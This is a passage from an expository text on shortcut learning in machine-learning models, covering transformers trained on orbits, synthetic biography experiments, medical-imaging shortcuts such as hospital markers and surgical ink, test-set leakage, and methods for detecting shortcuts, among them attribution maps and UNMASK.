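where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict positions also learns this law. They used a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models.

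Researchers simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On new systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 means no error). The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer (trained it a little further on a new task) to predict the force on a planet at each moment. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

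Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, on the results. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and none resembled Newton's law. When the researchers instead gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method, the same search found the correct law all five times.

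Symbolic regression returns some formula for almost any set of numbers, so nonsensical formulas mainly indicate that the force estimates were bad. They don't show that the network contains five strange laws of gravity.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network can't work out the mass from the positions, yet the force depends on it. This could make the task unfair, so Vafa and colleagues supplied two of the true forces for each test system, after which only the distance changes. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses matter to the motion. The search then gave $F\propto m_1e^{-r}$, which is simpler but still wrong.

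### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities that depend on Newton's laws, so Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test of what a network has learned. They based the test on inductive bias, because the way a network generalises from a few examples should indicate which properties of the input it relies on.

They call this test an inductive bias probe. In one of their simpler tasks, a counter moves along a row of five squares. It starts on the leftmost square, and each move is left, right or stay. The lists "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end on the second square. The researchers train a network on long lists of legal moves until it can continue them, then test whether it has learned to keep track of which square the counter is on.

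To do this, they assign each square a 0 or a 1 at random and label 100 lists of moves, each with the number of the square where it ends. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples and have it label other lists. They repeat this with a new random assignment and a fresh copy of the original network each time, until they have 100 fine-tuned copies.

They don't score the copies for accuracy, because a small set of examples may leave more than one correct way to continue. They measure consistency instead. Let $\phi(x)$ be the square where list $x$ ends, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the label that the copy fine-tuned on data set $D$ gives to it. The two scores are

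$$\text{respect}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguish}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

which they rescale so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that labels everything "1" would have a perfect score for respect and none for distinguishing, so both are necessary.

On the ordinary test, the top-ranked next move was legal every time for both the transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for respect and 0.68 for distinguishing, while the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both networks had the same training data, so the difference came from the design.

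For orbits, the labels were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The researchers compared the network with a reference model that received those quantities directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

In the board game Othello, a transformer chose legal moves 99.9% of the time, but it was more likely to wrongly treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This makes sense, since its original task required only the legal moves.

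The probe can underestimate what a model has learned, though. On Othello, a transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84, while the trained one scored 0.70 and 0.62. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the trained one got 95.6% right and the untrained one 75.4%. The trained network had clearly learned something useful about the board that the two scores did not reflect.

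Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on five solar systems. Most of the models' force estimates were also poor. But the models had only ten examples per system and weren't told that the numbers were forces, so this is weak evidence about whether they can apply Newton's law.

### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford replied in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the transformer had failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. The Stanford group made three changes to the design.

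Liu and colleagues began with the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate symbol, like a word. Neighbouring intervals start out with unrelated random representations, so the network has to learn from the data which intervals are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly ($R^2$ of 0.86), which makes it much harder to calculate a force that depends on distance. Using fewer intervals helped, but they preferred to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

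Vafa and colleagues had also tried ordinary numbers and found that they worked less well than symbols. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors, which build up when a network makes each prediction from its own previous ones. So they added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to cope with imperfect input. Ordinary numbers then gave better predictions than symbols.

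Even so, the network did not learn Newton's law. When the network could use the last 100 positions, a linear function of its internal values predicted the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). The network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done.

The last change was to let the network use only the two latest positions. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

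$$\vec r_{i+1}\approx 2\vec r_i-\vec r_{i-1}+(\Delta t)^2\,\vec a_i$$

where $\vec r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$ and $\vec a_i$ is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Apart from the two positions, only the acceleration is missing, so the network has to calculate something equivalent to it. The formula could now read the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, and the dimensions of the ellipse with only about 0.9.

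The orbits contained no errors in either case. The network learned ellipses when it could use a longer history of positions, and forces when it could use a shorter one. The version that learned ellipses made more accurate predictions, so anyone choosing between the two by prediction accuracy would have rejected the one that learned about force.

Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew what Newton's law requires. They argue that the assumption behind this choice is general, since in much of physics the future depends only on the present state. But someone looking for an unknown law would have to guess that the assumption applies.

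Their set-up was also simpler. Every orbit had the same sun, so the network could not learn how the force depends on the sun's mass. The evidence that it learned about force comes from linear probes, which are formulas fitted to a network's internal values. Probes can show that a quantity is present but not that the network uses it, as Vafa and colleagues point out. The evidence would be more convincing if the two-position network also passed their test of giving correct forces in new systems.

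### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

Presenting true facts in a fixed order can also affect what a language model learns from them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and generated a six-sentence biography for each. The sentences always gave the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work in that order. The phrasing varied between people, but each person had only one biography.

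They trained a language model from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as where a person was born. They then tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model could recite these people's biographies too, but its accuracy on the questions was sometimes as low as 0%. Larger models, longer training and other fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem.

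The reason seems to be where the model stored the facts. When it recites a biography, the birthplace comes after the name and the date of birth, so it can use both to predict the birthplace. There were 67,200 possible dates for 100,000 people, so on average the date alone narrows the choice to two or three people. A model can therefore complete much of a biography without linking the later facts to the name, but a question supplies only the name. When Allen-Zhu and Li examined the model's internal values, they found the facts spread over the other words of the biography instead of attached to the name.

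Accuracy rose substantially when the training data included several differently worded biographies of each person, or when the sentences were shuffled. The facts were the same, but the model now linked nearly all of them to the person's name. Varying only some people's biographies also improved accuracy on questions about the others, so the model had apparently learned a better way to store facts in general.

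Besides varying the wording, Allen-Zhu and Li found another solution, which was to mix the questions about half of the people into the training from the start instead of saving them for fine-tuning. The model then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly when each person had one fixed biography, and 77.7% when the biographies were more natural ones written by another language model. The content was the same as in the failed version, and the main difference was when the questions appeared in training.

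The benefit of variety also depended on the type of model. Models built like BERT mostly couldn't answer the questions even with varied biographies, except when the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as a day, month and year.

### From generated data to natural data

BERT did not learn forward chaining from generated data with correct labels, which is enough to show that correct labels don't guarantee that a model learns the right rule. But these experiments can't show how often models learn the wrong rule from correctly labelled natural data, which differ from generated data in ways that could make this more or less common.

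A famous person's life is described on the internet in many wordings, which is the condition under which the model could retrieve the facts. The failure should therefore mostly affect facts that appear only once or twice, and Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important texts for this reason. This would be difficult to confirm on a model trained on the internet, because a correct answer about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have come from a biography or from a quiz that contained the same question. Allen-Zhu and Li invented the people in their biographies to avoid that uncertainty.

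Natural tasks may not have a single correct rule. Zhang and colleagues note that a model that judges whether a review is favourable is supposed to learn that "happy" is a good sign. That is a statistical pattern, much like the one involving the number of rules in a logic problem, but learning it is part of the task. Failure on logic problems is therefore weak evidence about how well a model will classify reviews.

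Learning from generated problems can also carry over to real-world ones. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, a model that averaged 49.39% on a set of real-world benchmarks gained 8.10 points after training on logic problems that included statements with "all" or "some". Training on problems of the same depth with only if-then rules added 0.49 points. Even with the richer problems, the model's accuracy on logic problems still fell to chance when they became deep enough.

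Most of the networks in these experiments were also small. BERT, the orbit transformer and the biography models had between about 100 million and 700 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading language models. A model might behave differently if it were larger or had a different design, as the two-position network did when its design changed. Experiments on generated data can suggest which shortcuts to look for in such models, but researchers still have to test the models themselves.

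## Why ordinary tests miss a shortcut and which tests find it

A shortcut can pass a test drawn from the same source as the training data. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, there are equal numbers of each, and the background matches the label in 95% of the pictures. A model that uses only the background gets 95% of the training pictures right. It also scores about 95% on the test, because the background matches the label about as often there.

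The table compares it with a model that uses only the animal's shape and makes mistakes on a random 5% of pictures.

| Test pictures | Background only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 95% | 95% |
| Counterexample cases only | 0% | 95% |
| Background unrelated to the label | 50% | 95% |

In general, let $A$ be a model's accuracy on ordinary cases, $C$ its accuracy on counterexamples, and $q$ the share of test cases in which the shortcut agrees with the label. The model then scores

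$$qA+(1-q)\,C$$

The background model has $A=1$ and $C=0$, so its score is $q$. When $q$ is 0.95, getting every counterexample right instead of none adds only five points to the score, and a few extra mistakes on ordinary cases can cancel that out. A bigger test set from the same source only makes the 95% estimate more precise. If the background agrees with the label in every picture, there are no counterexamples, and the background model scores 100%.

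### X-rays, ink and discharge summaries

The best-known real examples come from medical imaging between 2018 and 2021. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. They measured its performance by the AUC, the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

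The researchers also scored the two institutions separately. The AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, well below the combined 0.931. The combined AUC can be higher because it also compares X-rays from different institutions, and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH.

A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one doesn't use the image at all. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Among pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the rule ranks $0.91\times0.80\approx0.73$ correctly and $0.09\times0.20\approx0.02$ wrongly. The remaining quarter are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

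A network can easily apply such a rule because X-rays contain plenty of evidence of where they came from. A second network, trained to identify the institution, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right.

To find out how much this mattered, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. Every set had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but they varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the institutions.

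| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, same institutions | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the institution predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the same-source test and the worse it seemed to do in Indiana. Indiana supplied only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each figure in the last column could be off by about 0.09 either way. That makes the harm much less certain than the inflated test scores. In the first experiment, too, the network did no worse in Indiana than at either of its training institutions taken alone.

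The records were mostly accurate, but they contained a pattern. Mount Sinai's X-rays came largely from patients too ill to go to the radiology department, so we would expect more pneumonia among them. However, the program that extracted the labels from Mount Sinai's written reports also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility, which made the labels inconsistent between the institutions. This inconsistency can't be the main explanation for the gap between the two tests, because the gap practically disappeared in the balanced set, where the labels came from the same programs.

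COVID-19 detection was a more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used the same approach as several recently published detectors. They combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore perfectly predicted the label. The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from this mixture but lost half of that performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

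DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the gap, which was the same in simpler models. An infected person can have a normal X-ray, but the gap remained even when they counted a Valencian patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Performance also dropped a lot when they trained on the Valencian pictures and tested on the first set, although all the Valencian pictures came from one region. Most individual records were probably sound, but the collection was badly put together. All its sick patients came from journals and all its healthy ones from the NIH, a split that no hospital would have.

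In the third case, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial skin-cancer network approved as a medical device in Europe. They gave it three sets of pictures of 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas: without surgical ink, with ink on the surrounding skin, and cropped to remove the ink. The network correctly cleared 84.1% of the harmless moles without ink, 45.8% with ink and 97.2% after cropping. The ink therefore made it call many harmless moles cancer. A likely reason is that doctors often mark suspicious moles, so ink and melanoma would tend to appear together even in correct training records, but the experiment did not examine the network's training data.

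Newer language models also react to details that shouldn't matter. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) gave hospital discharge summaries to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and asked whether the patient had each of sixteen diseases. They asked every question twice, changing only the word for the patient's gender in the prompt. The two answers differed in 53.5% of cases for high blood pressure, the worst result, and in 35.1% for diabetes. The lowest rate for any disease was 9.7%.

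The summaries were identical both times, so errors in them can't explain the difference. But a discharge summary usually reveals the patient's sex through words like "he" and "she", so one of the two prompts probably contradicted it. Some of the answers may have changed because of that contradiction rather than because of what the model had learned about men and women. The experiment also doesn't show which pattern in Meta's training data led to this behavior.

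### How common leakage is in published research

A test score can also be too high because information about the answers has leaked into the test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews of errors in 17 research fields and counted 294 papers affected by leakage. They consider this a lower bound, because fields use different names for the same mistake and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The count doesn't measure how common leakage is, because they were looking for reviews that reported failures. In many of the systematic reviews, though, most of the papers examined had such errors.

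Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Four occur when training and test cases aren't properly separated: having no test set, preparing the data with the test cases included, choosing features with the test cases included, and having duplicates in both sets. A fifth is using a feature that the model shouldn't have, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs when the task is to predict high blood pressure. In the other three, the test cases don't match the scientific claim, because they predate the training cases, depend on them (as when both sets include the same patient), or come from a biased sample. The EEG recordings that shared a block with the training data were dependent in this way.

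Leakage can inflate a test score even when the model hasn't learned a shortcut. Suppose a model gets 70% of new cases right, and 30% of the test cases are duplicates of training cases that it has memorised. It scores $0.3\times100\%+0.7\times70\%=79\%$. Removing the duplicates from the test lowers the score to 70% without changing the model. By contrast, a model that relies on patients' use of blood-pressure drugs is itself defective, because it will fail on anyone who hasn't yet been diagnosed.

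Correcting leakage can change a field's conclusions. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in every such paper they reviewed. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

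### Testing on data from another source

The most obvious alternative to a same-source test is to test the model on labelled cases collected somewhere else. By the formula above, the accuracy of a model that uses only a shortcut equals the rate at which the shortcut agrees with the label in the new place. If the background there agrees with the label half the time, the model's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%.

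Testing at a new hospital misses any shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that, at new hospitals, networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospital, a network can use it and still pass the test. They concluded that shortcuts partly explained even the half of the performance that remained in Valencia.

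Zech and colleagues mention a shortcut that may exist at almost every hospital. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung also show the tube that doctors have inserted to treat it. A network that relies on the tube could do well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

A large drop is also hard to interpret. The new hospital may have different machines, sicker patients or different labelling rules, and any of these can lower the score of a model that uses the right feature. DeGrave and colleagues had to test several such explanations before they could attribute the drop to shortcuts.

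A hospital can have the same problem even if it trains a model solely for its own use. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays every time, and pneumonia was less common in the emergency department (32.8% against 41.1% in the wards). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's X-rays were archived with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

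### Scoring groups separately

Developers can often find a shortcut without collecting new data. They divide the ordinary test cases by label and by the suspected shortcut, then score each group. A model that relies on the background does well on cows on grass and camels on sand, but badly on cows on sand and camels on grass.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used such scores for BERT models they had trained to recognise toxic online comments. They divided the comments into sixteen groups by whether the comment was toxic and which of eight identities it mentioned (such as Muslim, black or female). Average accuracy was 92.59%, but accuracy in the worst group was 58.97%.

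Measuring accuracy separately for each group requires someone to think of the shortcut first and label every test case for it. The counterexample groups are also small. If the shortcut agrees with the correct label in 95% of 1,000 test cases, only 50 are counterexamples, and a model with a true accuracy of 50% on such cases could easily score anywhere from 36% to 64% on them. Comparing many groups can also make a model look worse than it is. If its true accuracy were 90% in each of sixteen groups of 50 cases, its lowest group score would typically be about 82%, by chance alone. And when the shortcut agrees with the label in every case, as in the COVID-19 collection, there are no counterexamples to test.

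### Shuffling and removing parts of the input

When the data is in a table, developers can test a suspected column by shuffling its values among the test cases while leaving the other columns unchanged. If the column records the background, the background model's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, while the shape model's stays at 95%. Shah and colleagues used this test to find that their networks relied on only the simplest of fifty features.

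Shuffling works poorly when two columns contain the same information. If a model uses both the hospital's name and a patient number that identifies the hospital, shuffling either one alone may have little effect, so both look harmless. Shuffling can also create impossible cases, such as a newborn with a forty-year medical history, and a model's mistakes on those don't mean much. With photographs there is usually no column to shuffle, because the traces of a hospital are spread across the whole picture.

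A related test is to shuffle the labels before training. A model trained on labels that have nothing to do with the content should score at chance on held-out cases. If it does better, as the EEG networks did with arbitrary block labels, something other than the content predicts the labels. This tests how the researchers collected and divided the data, but it doesn't establish what a model trained on the true labels relies on.

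Another test removes the part of the input that should matter, for instance by covering the lungs in an X-ray. A model that depends on the lungs should then do no better than guessing. Clarke and colleagues tested language models on questions without the numbers needed to answer them. The models still did better than guessing, so the questions must have contained other clues.

If a model succeeds without the crucial input, that proves a shortcut is available, but not that a model given the whole input uses it. Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger made this objection about the sentence-pair task in 2022, in a paper titled *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*. Failure can be misleading too. A network may get an X-ray with a black rectangle over the lungs wrong only because the image is unlike anything in the training data.

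### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives every part of an input a number for how much it contributed to the model's score. Unlike the tests above, it doesn't require anyone to name a shortcut in advance. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called expected gradients, in which the contribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\right]$$

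Here $f$ is the model's score, $x$ is the picture, $x'$ is a randomly chosen comparison picture and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the two pictures in varying proportions, measures how sensitive the score is to a given pixel, and multiplies that sensitivity by the difference between the pictures at that pixel.

For a linear model, the formula reduces to a feature's weight times the feature's difference from its average. Suppose a model's score for "cow" is four times the picture's greenness plus a measure of cow-like shape, where both features range from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. For a cow with greenness 0.9 and shape 1, the greenness contributes $4\times0.4=1.6$ and the shape $1\times0.5=0.5$. A map would therefore highlight the grass more than the cow.

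Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used such maps in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) to examine a classifier that was good at recognising horses. For many horse pictures, the map highlighted the bottom left corner instead of the animal. The pictures in the data were correctly labelled, but about a fifth of those showing horses had a line of text in that corner naming the source. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the text was removed, and it reported a horse when the text was pasted onto a picture of a car.

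Looking through thousands of maps would take too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar maps. A person can then check a few typical examples from each group and notice an odd group, such as one whose maps highlight a corner.

Maps work best when the shortcut occupies a particular place in the image. In the COVID-19 study they often highlighted the lungs, correctly, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. A map that highlights the lungs doesn't prove the method is sound, because it shows where the model found a pattern but not what the pattern was. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes classifiers that each check a data set for one named shortcut. In COVIDx, an openly available collection of COVID-19 X-rays, these classifiers detected differences in sharpness and contrast between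 patients with and without the disease. A network that used sharpness could produce a map centred on the lungs. The classifiers detected neither shortcut in three collections that medical professionals had put together, though these might still contain others.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested the maps themselves in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted artificial shortcuts in training pictures and confirmed that the models relied on them. They then tested whether several kinds of explanation, including attribution maps, would reveal the shortcut to someone who didn't already know it. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. This fits the successes of Lapuschkin and DeGrave, who found shortcuts that were visible objects a person could recognise as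 irrelevant. A map with nothing suspicious in it is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. The maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a shortcut when it didn't.

### Small edits

A map only suggests a shortcut, so the next step is to change the suspected feature and see whether the model's answer changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a healthy patient. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million (13.85 in log odds) for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the sick one.

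Any change to a picture can affect a network, so the researchers also exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size. Hardly any had as large an effect as the marker. The figures come from one pair of X-rays, but the control makes it very unlikely that the network was merely reacting to the image being changed. A similar control would help with the discharge summaries, where swapping another unimportant word would show how often the model changes its answer for no reason.

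All these edits should leave the answer unchanged, so a model can pass every one of these tests by ignoring its input and always answering "no". Developers therefore also need edits that should change the answer, such as swapping the subject and object in "the doctor visited the lawyer". Most of the hundred copies of BERT handled that swap badly. The inductive bias probe uses two scores so that a model can't succeed in a similarly trivial way.

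Edits that should change the answer are harder to make for X-rays, because someone has to draw convincing signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 look as if they came from the COVID-19 collection, and the reverse. Converting an image to COVID-19 made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but the conversions often changed markers and borders too. The team's detectors classified the converted images as the other class. This indicates that the conversions changed most of what the detectors relied on, but it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to the lungs.

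### Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, automates both guessing a shortcut and editing text to test for it. They tried it on the same task as McCoy and colleagues, which is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model first reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, so a computer can check the whole set for it.

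The language model proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the system removed duplicates and faulty code. UNMASK then tested whether each pattern predicted a label, repeated the test on separate examples and kept the ten best. One pattern, negation in the second sentence, multiplied the odds of the label "contradiction" by 2.86.

A trained model may not use the patterns found in the data. To test this, UNMASK first checks whether the model chooses the label associated with a pattern too often on counterexamples. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving how the two sentences are related. The line of code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. If removing the pattern reliably lowers the trained model's probability for the associated label, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut that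 the model uses.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns. When the sentences shared many words, removing that overlap lowered the probability BERT gave to "implies" by 11 to 15 points on average. RoBERTa, a similar model trained more extensively on text, used only six patterns. Both had learned the task from the same examples, so statistics about the data alone could not have revealed this difference. Both models are old, and Ravuru and Srivastava chose them because earlier research had established which shortcuts they use. The results are therefore a good check of the method, but they don't show which shortcuts current models use.

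The tenth pattern combined words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second. It multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten, more than any other pattern did, yet the test did not show that either model used it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong pattern in the data needn't affect the model. That is true in principle, but this example is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as for some patterns that BERT did use. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for a firm result.

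Words like "terrible" predict a negative film review because they are part of what makes it negative, so they shouldn't count as shortcuts. As another check, UNMASK tested thirteen such patterns in two collections of reviews and found that BERT depended on none of them when the edits preserved the opinion.

The distinction worked less well for toxic comments. Six of the ten patterns the method found were mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation, which shouldn't make a comment toxic, and it found them without a list of identities to look for. But it also reported words like "idiot" and "stupid" as a shortcut, and removing them had the largest effect, about 67 points for BERT. An insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so a comment without it may no longer deserve the label. A person still has to decide which patterns are shortcuts and which belong to the task.

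Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench2, a collection of better and worse answers for testing reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In different parts of the collection, length, formatting and headings predicted which answer was preferred. The researchers did not test any reward models here, so they showed only that a model could use these features as shortcuts.

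The edits are fairly reliable. Of 100 checked, 94 left the correct answer unchanged. But when an example contains several of the patterns, UNMASK normally removes them together, so the measured drop is the most that any one of them could have contributed. UNMASK also finds only patterns that can be expressed in a line of code, such as negation or sentence length. It would usually miss a model's reliance on a writer's style or the general subject of a text.

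## What can be changed in the data and in the training

Once a test has exposed a shortcut, developers can change the data, the training method or both. Many people would start by collecting better data. They would argue that the learning method isn't to blame, because a dataset in which every cow stands on grass was never good.

There is good evidence for this view. Shuffling the food and poison stopped the digital creatures from alternating, and moving the coin in 2% of the levels greatly improved the game-playing agent. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) provide an even clearer case in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They made several versions of the Waterbirds data, in which every picture is a photograph of a bird pasted onto a separate photograph of land or water, so researchers can choose how often the background matches the bird.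 They trained a network in the ordinary way on each version and measured its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background it handles worst.

| How often the background matched the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38.4% |
| 95% | 73.8% |
| 50% | 91.9% |

A network trained and tested only on birds against plain grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so balancing the backgrounds removed most of the problem. Developers who know about a shortcut and can get counterexamples should use them.

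Breaking a misleading pattern in the data works only if developers know which pattern to break. If "good data" just means data without shortcuts, then good data prevent shortcut learning by definition, but that definition doesn't help anyone check a data set. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, points out that two causal processes can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable. No statistic calculated from the data can tell them apart, so some of the information has to come from outside the data.

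The data are also not the only cause. Puli and colleagues rescued their linear model by changing the loss and nothing else.

### Balancing one pattern leaves others

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, studied how hard it is to build a language data set without giveaway words. They call a task a competency problem if no single simple feature, such as one word, gives any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means that

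$$p(y=1\mid x_i=1)=\tfrac12$$

for every word $i$, where $x_i=1$ means that the word is present. "Amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but it also occurs in sarcastic and negated sentences. A test of whether a machine understands reviews therefore shouldn't reward it for spotting the word.

People don't choose examples that evenly. Suppose somebody draws reviews from a balanced source but throws away a share $r$ of the unfavourable ones that contain "amazing". All the favourable reviews with the word survive, along with a share $1-r$ of the unfavourable ones. Among the surviving reviews with the word, the share of favourable ones is

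$$\frac{1}{1+(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r=0.1$, it is 52.6%. The number of reviews doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more in the same way doesn't reduce the bias.

It does make the bias easier to detect. If a word occurs $n$ times and a share $\hat p$ of those reviews are favourable, the usual test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\hat p-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

For a share of 52.6%, $z$ is about 0.5 after 100 occurrences and about 5.3 after 10,000. The share could easily be luck in the first case but almost certainly isn't in the second. A model trained on the larger set can learn from the same extra evidence.

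Gardner and colleagues applied the test to 28,000 words in SNLI, a well-known collection of sentence pairs. A 1% threshold would flag about 280 of them by chance, so they used a far stricter one. A very large number of words still failed. Some were obvious giveaways like "nobody", but "for" and "to" also failed because they occur slightly too often in pairs labelled "neutral", which hardly anyone reading the examples would have suspected.

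They then gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the model assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 most skewed words than for the 50 least skewed ones. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the words may have a different effect in whole sentences.

With enough effort, developers could perhaps balance all 28,000 words. But those words form about 392 million pairs, and balancing each word doesn't balance the pairs. The logic problems about Alice had the same difficulty, with too many predictive counts to remove together. No one could balance every combination, because a sentence's meaning comes from its combination of words, and a model would have nothing to learn if no combination predicted the label.

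Someone therefore has to decide which patterns are too simple to count. Gardner and colleagues admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Their claim that every single-word pattern is spurious seems too strong for many practical purposes because, as they concede, "amazing" is a useful clue for someone who only wants to sort reviews.

One popular remedy is to edit existing examples slightly and relabel them. Gardner and colleagues show, under strong assumptions, that such edits can in practice remove single-word patterns only if they change the label about half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no words in the edited questions had a detectable bias toward either label. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as much bias as the originals. This is to be expected,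 because most words in a review stay the same after the edit and now appear with the opposite label.

Adding varied cases can also make a model worse on the original ones. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, a model predicts which of two optimisation programs will do better on a problem. Stretching the scale of the candidate solutions' scores doesn't change how the programs perform, because they use only the solutions' ranking, but it reduced the model's $R^2$ from 0.85 to 0.23. Training on stretched cases as well raised the $R^2$ on such cases to at least 0.53, but in some experiments lowered it on the original cases by up to 0.31.

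Giving the model ranks instead of scores worked better, with an $R^2$ of 0.66 on both kinds of case. The researchers could do this because they knew exactly which information the programs ignore, which developers of an animal classifier don't know about photographs. Even with that knowledge, the scores would have looked better if the researchers had run only a same-source test.

### Training on the worst group

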